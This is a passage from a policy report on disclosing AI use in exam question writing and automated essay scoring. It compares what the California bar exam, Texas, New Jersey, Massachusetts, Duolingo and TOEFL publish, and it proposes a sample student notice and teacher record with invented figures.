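A student who did receive undisclosed AI feedback faces the same difficulty. The finished text rarely proves who wrote it, and only the university can look at the marker's drafts or software records. The California Supreme Court could order the State Bar to explain itself, but a student needs the university to have kept a record and to be willing to share it.

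### What earlier disclosure could have changed

In California, telling the people in charge would have mattered most. Staff noticed the missing topics on 16 October 2024, and the State Bar had until 1 November to buy the NCBE's questions instead, after which it had no other source. If warned in those two weeks, the Committee and the Court could have gone back to the old exam, which would also have meant testing in person, without the software that later failed. They might well have gone ahead with the new exam anyway, since the State Bar wanted to save money and AI was not forbidden.

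A notice to candidates would have come too late to allow the purchase of other questions. California's new rule for AI-generated exam content, described earlier, requires 60 days' notice. For this exam, the deadline would have been 27 December, eight weeks after the last chance to buy replacements. The notice would not have corrected any questions or kept the software running, but candidates could still have used the information. In February the State Bar offered a full refund to anyone who withdrew, and some might have decided differently if they had known about the AI questions.

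The Texas education agency had described its scoring engine in a public document in 2023, before the tests that Dallas challenged, so secrecy about the engine doesn't explain the scores that rose on rescoring. In Massachusetts, a notice would not have prevented the wrong scores, though it might have prompted more teachers to check. People in both states also needed to be able to see doubtful scores and afford to challenge them.

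Disclosing AI use could have made the most difference in the university case, because the whole dispute was about whether the marker had used AI. If the university had required markers to record any use of AI and tell students about it, the student could have asked for that record instead of relying on a detector. The record might have confirmed the marker's account and prevented the complaint, though it would not have shown whether the feedback was any good.

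## What testing programmes publish and what a notice could say

Anyone can download a report of more than 60 pages about the software that scores written answers on Texas tests. In New Jersey, where one of the companies involved in the Texas test also runs the state test, the state's model letter to parents doesn't mention scoring software. Most families will never open a technical report, so where a programme publishes information matters almost as much as whether it does.

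### Three American states

A dagger marks facts from a technical report. The rest comes from public pages and press coverage.

| | New Jersey | Massachusetts | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI write questions? | No, officials told reporters | Not on the scoring page | Outside the scope of its scoring report |
| Does software score answers? | Yes, officials told reporters | Yes, for essays | Yes |
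| Kind of model | "Not generative AI" | Learns from essays that people scored | Two models per question, fitted to human scores† |
| Share that people score | About 25% planned | 10% of essays in grades 3–8, all in grade 10 | At least 25%; 28% in spring 2024† |
| Agreement with human scorers | Not in the letter or FAQ | Not on the scoring page | Short answers: 87% identical; essays: QWK of 0.81–0.92† |
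| Results by group | Not in the letter or FAQ | Not on the scoring page | For seven groups† |
| Model updates | Not in the letter or FAQ | Not on the scoring page | Retrained that season, then rescored everything† |
| Route to a rescore | Automatic for a few pupils; no request procedure in the FAQ | Not on the scoring page | By a person, through the district, with a possible fee |

Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* covers the basics on one page of plain English. A parent can quickly learn from it how likely it is that a person read the essay, but not how often the scoring engine is right. It also misleadingly describes professional scorers hired "to score all essays", although people check only a tenth of those in grades 3 to 8.

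The New Jersey Department of Education's *Sample Letter to Parents/Guardians Explaining Updates to Statewide Spring 2026 Assessments* covers the dates, the length of each session and how the questions adapt to each pupil. In the department's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the answer to "How will writing be scored?" gives the two parts of the rubric but doesn't mention software. The department also publishes the full rubrics in *Writing Rubrics for the NJSLA-A and the NJGPA-A*.

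News coverage gave parents more detail than the letter did. According to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, software would score most of the writing, and Cambium, the company that runs the test, expected people to score about a quarter. On the previous test, about 90% of essays received only an automated score, so the new test was meant to involve more human scoring. Including this in the letter would have reassured parents.

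The FAQ does describe one safeguard. If a pupil is within two points of the pass mark and got the lowest possible score on both writing rubrics, "an additional human scorer" reviews the essay. The word "additional" could make a parent think a person had already scored it. The safeguard is also narrow, since a pupil one point short of passing doesn't qualify if their writing score is just above the minimum.

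In March, Migueis (2026) complained in *NJDOE’s Ghost Deliverables* that the state had released no evidence of the new test's accuracy. In a reply to a records request, posted online in June, the New Jersey Department of Education (2026) wrote that data on reliability and score accuracy had "not yet been calculated". The missing data covered the whole test, not just the essays, and nobody can calculate such figures before pupils have taken a test. But families needed the figures by August, when the first results came out.

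### What the Texas report adds

According to the Texas Education Agency's report on spring 2024, software gave about a tenth of the 3.2 million essays an automatic 0. Most of these had eight words or fewer, or consisted largely of text copied from the passage or instructions. No person scored them, and the random human check leaves them out. Most of the zeros are probably right, but families can't question the automatic-zero rule if they don't know it exists.

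The engine looks about as consistent as a second human scorer, but not clearly better. On a random sample of short answers, it matched the final human score 87.1% of the time, while two people matched each other 84.8% of the time. However, Texas had already retrained the engine on about a quarter of those answers. Even if it matched every answer in that quarter, it must have matched roughly 83% of the rest. The comparison also favours the engine because experts had corrected some of the final human scores.

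For pupils still learning English, the engine's average scores were within 0.04 standard deviations of human scorers' averages. This is reassuring, though score compression can hide bias when averages are compared.

The report is also getting old. The Texas Education Agency's list of additional reports includes some from 2025, but the newest scoring study on it is still the one for spring 2024. Texas trains separate models for each question and usually releases questions after using them, so these figures mostly describe models that no longer score answers.

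A current report wouldn't help a pupil whose rescore comes too late. The Longview News-Journal reports that results arrive weeks after the school year ends and some pupils spend those weeks thinking they have failed.

### What "not generative AI" leaves out

New Jersey's spokesperson, Michael Yaple, said Cambium does not use generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. The Gatesville Messenger's *Texas will use computers to grade written answers on STAAR exams* quotes a similar assurance about the Texas engine.

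A parent can learn from this that the engine produces a score rather than text, so nobody is pasting essays into a chatbot. The poor results for LLMs that score from a prompt don't apply to this engine.

But the statement doesn't address accuracy, and an engine that can't invent facts can still give a good essay a 0. Nor does it rule out a language model, since one that processes text without writing any isn't generative. In a 2022 press release, Cambium Assessment said it had been using neural networks, including transformers, the design behind ChatGPT. The Texas report calls one of the two models for each essay "the classical model", which suggests that the other is a neural network.

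The emphasis also changes with the audience. *Empowering Educators with Innovative AI-Based Assessment Solutions* (2023), a profile of Cambium by the trade association SIIA, promotes the engine as "state-of-the-art artificial intelligence".

Parents could also ask about the training data. The plan was to train New Jersey's engine on answers from October and November, but pupils took the real tests between March and May. On the advice of its technical committee, Texas retrains its engine on answers from the test itself, so that the engine reflects how pupils are writing that season. New Jersey could tell parents whether it does the same.

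Any such statement needs a date, because scoring methods can change. *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* (Gibson, 2024) reports that New Hampshire, another Cambium customer, switched back to human scorers for 2024 after at least five years of automated scoring. A page stating that software scores most essays there would have been wrong that spring.

### Two English-language tests

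The Duolingo English Test and TOEFL programmes both publish long technical manuals, *Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025) and *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna et al., 2025). A dagger again marks facts from these manuals.

| | Duolingo English Test | TOEFL |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI write questions? | Yes, and people review every question† | "Proprietary technological capabilities" generate some content, which people review† |
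| Does AI score answers? | Yes | Yes |
| Kind of model | Combines measured features, including a language model's coherence rating† | Learns to match measured features to human scores† |
| Human involvement | At least two people check each session for cheating† | People score some of the answers |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.84 for speaking, 0.85 for writing† | 0.86 to 0.89† |
| Checks by group | Questions, by gender, nationality and age† | Scoring models, by subgroup† |
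| Model updates | Compares scores just before and after each update† | Refines models regularly† |

Duolingo is much more open about its questions. Its manual names GPT-3 as the model that wrote reading passages and answer options. A TOEFL candidate who reads about "proprietary technological capabilities" may not realise that this could mean AI. Jackson reported that most of ETS's test content now starts as an AI draft, though TOEFL's share may differ.

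The companies' simpler documents describe scoring less carefully. A Duolingo leaflet describes an engine trained to understand language ability "the same way that expert human raters do". Yet Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026) explains that the AI analyses language features and does not judge as a person would. Duolingo's blog says that scores are "reviewed", which a student could take to mean that a person checks them, but the human review described in the manual is a check for cheating. Students can appeal against those security decisions for free, but that doesn't help someone who thinks the AI scored an essay too low.

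ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* calls human rating "a critical component" of scoring because the engines are trained on human ratings. A teacher could easily conclude that a person rates every answer. The manual is clearer in a sentence quoted by TOEFL Resources (2025), a test-preparation blog, which explains that human raters step in when the engine has low confidence or has difficulty.

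The most useful number for a student may be the standard error of measurement in Duolingo's manual, which is roughly how much a score would vary if the same person took the test again. It is 4.4 points on a scale from 10 to 160. A student who gets 115 when a university requires 120 may have been unlucky.

Duolingo also has responsible-AI standards on validity, fairness, privacy and transparency. They commit the company to checking AI-written content for bias and documenting how it uses AI. But Duolingo wrote these standards and evaluates itself against them, so they are weaker evidence than its external review against the professional *Standards*.

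### Model cards and fact sheets

Software developers already have a short format for this kind of information. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a one- or two-page document that accompanies a machine-learning model. It covers the model's purpose, uses to avoid, the data used to train and test it, test results for different groups of people, and known limits.

A school that uses a general-purpose chatbot to score essays needs a card for the whole set-up, not just for the chatbot, because accuracy also depends on the prompt, the rubric and the question.

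*STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024), from Education Service Center Region 13, an agency that supports school districts, comes closer to what Texas teachers need. It is quick to read because it lists common beliefs about the scoring engine next to corrections. But one of the listed misconceptions, "AI computers are the sole determinants of ECR scores" (ECRs are essays), was true for most pupils in spring 2024, when software alone decided the scores of about 71% of essays. Because the format is built around correcting critics, it also has no natural place for faults they haven't noticed.

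None of the experiments described earlier tested whether teachers could use a model card. The closest evidence is discouraging, since accuracy figures didn't change the Leuven teaching assistants' preferences. A card may therefore need to include guidance on using accuracy figures as well as the figures themselves.

### Test security and gaming

Programmes can show how scoring works without revealing live questions. Texas could publish scored examples whenever it releases old questions. Duolingo has so many questions that two test sessions are unlikely to share one, and it offers unlimited free practice tests from a separate pool.

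The concern that published scoring details help test takers game the system is harder to dismiss. According to the TOEFL manual, the features its engine uses to score an email task include the number of sentences and the use of hedge words and modal verbs, as signs of politeness. Duolingo's manual lists words per second and the share of advanced words. A coach could turn these features into tips within minutes, though the tips might not work because the lists don't include the weights.

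The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Powers, Burstein and colleagues published in 2001. Writing experts received detailed information about ETS's e-rater and tried to write essays that it would score wrongly. They were better at getting scores that were too high than too low. Informed experts could therefore fool e-rater, but the experiment didn't test students, and it can't show how much the information helped because every writer had it.

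Walsh and Ivan's tests with padded answers suggest that newer engines may be harder to fool. Keeping the method secret doesn't prevent attempts to fool them, since some of Hsu and colleagues' interviewees wrote to suit their guesses about the grader.

A better experiment would show the engine's feature list to half of a group of students, then have all the students' writing scored by the engine and by people who didn't know who had seen the list. If the list raised only the engine's scores, the students would have gamed the engine, but if it raised both sets of scores, they would have learned to write better.

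Until someone runs that experiment, the compromise in the professional *Standards* seems reasonable, which is to describe the engine in general terms without giving its exact rules. Whether to publish thresholds needs more thought. Texas risks little by publishing its eight-word limit, because it sends very short essays to an expert if the engine scores them above the minimum. Publishing its 80% limit for copied text is riskier, since a pupil could copy 75% of an essay and hope for some credit.

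### A notice for students

This example is for an imaginary school writing test, scored from 1 to 6, and all its figures are invented.

> AI drafted the essay question. Two teachers checked it, and 400 pupils tried it first. AI gave your essay its first score, using the rubric on our website. A person rescored about one essay in four, and that person's score counts. Your report shows whether a person scored yours. In a test, the AI and a teacher gave the same score to 66 of every 100 essays, while two teachers gave the same score to 69. The AI often scores the best essays too low and the weakest too high. If your score looks wrong, you can ask your teacher for a free rescore by 30 June. A person will score your essay without seeing the first score, and your score cannot go down.

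The first paragraph gives pupils information that California's bar candidates lacked. It mentions the trial because expert review alone missed many bad questions in California. The second paragraph responds to interviewees' repeated requests for human checking. It also tells each pupil whether anyone checked their own score, which a general promise of human review can't do.

The accuracy figures include the rate for two teachers because 66 out of 100 would seem very poor without that comparison. The sentence about the best and weakest essays reflects score compression. Pupils can also learn from it that a score may be too high, an error the students in Li and colleagues' experiment rarely noticed.

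The rescore is free because the Dallas fee discouraged districts from challenging small errors. The second scorer doesn't see the first score because the Greek teachers often stayed close to a wrong mark. The promise that scores can't fall means some scores that are too high will stand, but without it a pupil with a doubtful score might be afraid to ask for a rescore.

### A record for teachers

The record for the same imaginary test fits on one page, and its figures are also invented. The last column gives the earlier finding behind each line and isn't part of the record.

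| Item | What the record contains | Finding behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model A, version 4, with the prompt of 12 March. We repeat our tests before any change and issue a new record. | ChatGPT's average marks shifted between versions |
| Question | AI drafted 40 questions from the curriculum. Teachers rejected 28. We tried the other 12 with 400 pupils each and chose one. | Polish teachers' approval didn't guarantee that a question worked |
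| Prompt | It contains the full rubric and six scored essays. | Some of the most accurate prompts contained no rubric |
| Human scoring | People score a random 10% of essays and the 15% with the lowest confidence. Your class list marks these. | Teachers need to know which scores nobody has checked |
| Accuracy | We tested 2,000 essays. The AI matched the teacher's score on 50% of essays worth 1, 70% worth 2, 75% worth 3, 70% worth 4, 50% worth 5 and 30% worth 6. | A good average can hide failures at both ends of the scale |
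| Confidence | The AI matched the teacher on 42% of its lowest-confidence essays and 70% of the rest. | A low tag alone made teachers change right marks as well as wrong ones |
| Groups | Among essays with the same human score, the AI scored English learners 0.1 points lower. We have not tested essays by dyslexic pupils. | Comparing plain averages can hide bias |
| Repeat scoring | A second run changed 6% of scores, all by one point. | The same model and prompt can give different scores |
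| Automatic zeros | Nearly empty or mostly copied essays get a 0. People check a tenth of these. | Texas had no human check on such essays |
| Comments | AI writes the comment beside each score. It may not be the real reason, so check it against the essay. | A convincing rationale may be unfaithful |
| What to do | Score a few essays before you look at the AI's scores. Then read any essay whose score doesn't fit the pupil's usual work. | A teacher in Massachusetts spotted scores that didn't fit the writing |

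A teacher can work out from the confidence line that about 30% of the unchecked scores would differ from a human's. Not all of these differences are errors, because two teachers also disagree on 31% of essays. But a single score is too uncertain to be the only basis for deciding whether a pupil moves to a different class.

Both documents leave out quadratic weighted kappa because few pupils or teachers could interpret it. The percentages for each score level are more useful, and a full technical report can include the kappa. Both documents also leave out responsible-AI principles, because ethical language had little effect on students in Garcia's experiment. They omit the phrase "not generative AI" because it wouldn't be true of this engine.

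The notice also leaves out cost. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that automated scoring would save Texas $15 million to $20 million a year. Taxpayers should know that, but it doesn't help a pupil decide whether to ask for a rescore.

The notice leaves out the exact limits for automatic zeros because they would be easy to exploit. It also leaves out any list of words or features that raise a score, and the prompt while the question is in use.

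The student notice should go on the score report, directly above the score. The people Hsu and colleagues interviewed made little use of what they had heard about the grader in a lecture, and a separate web page would probably work no better.
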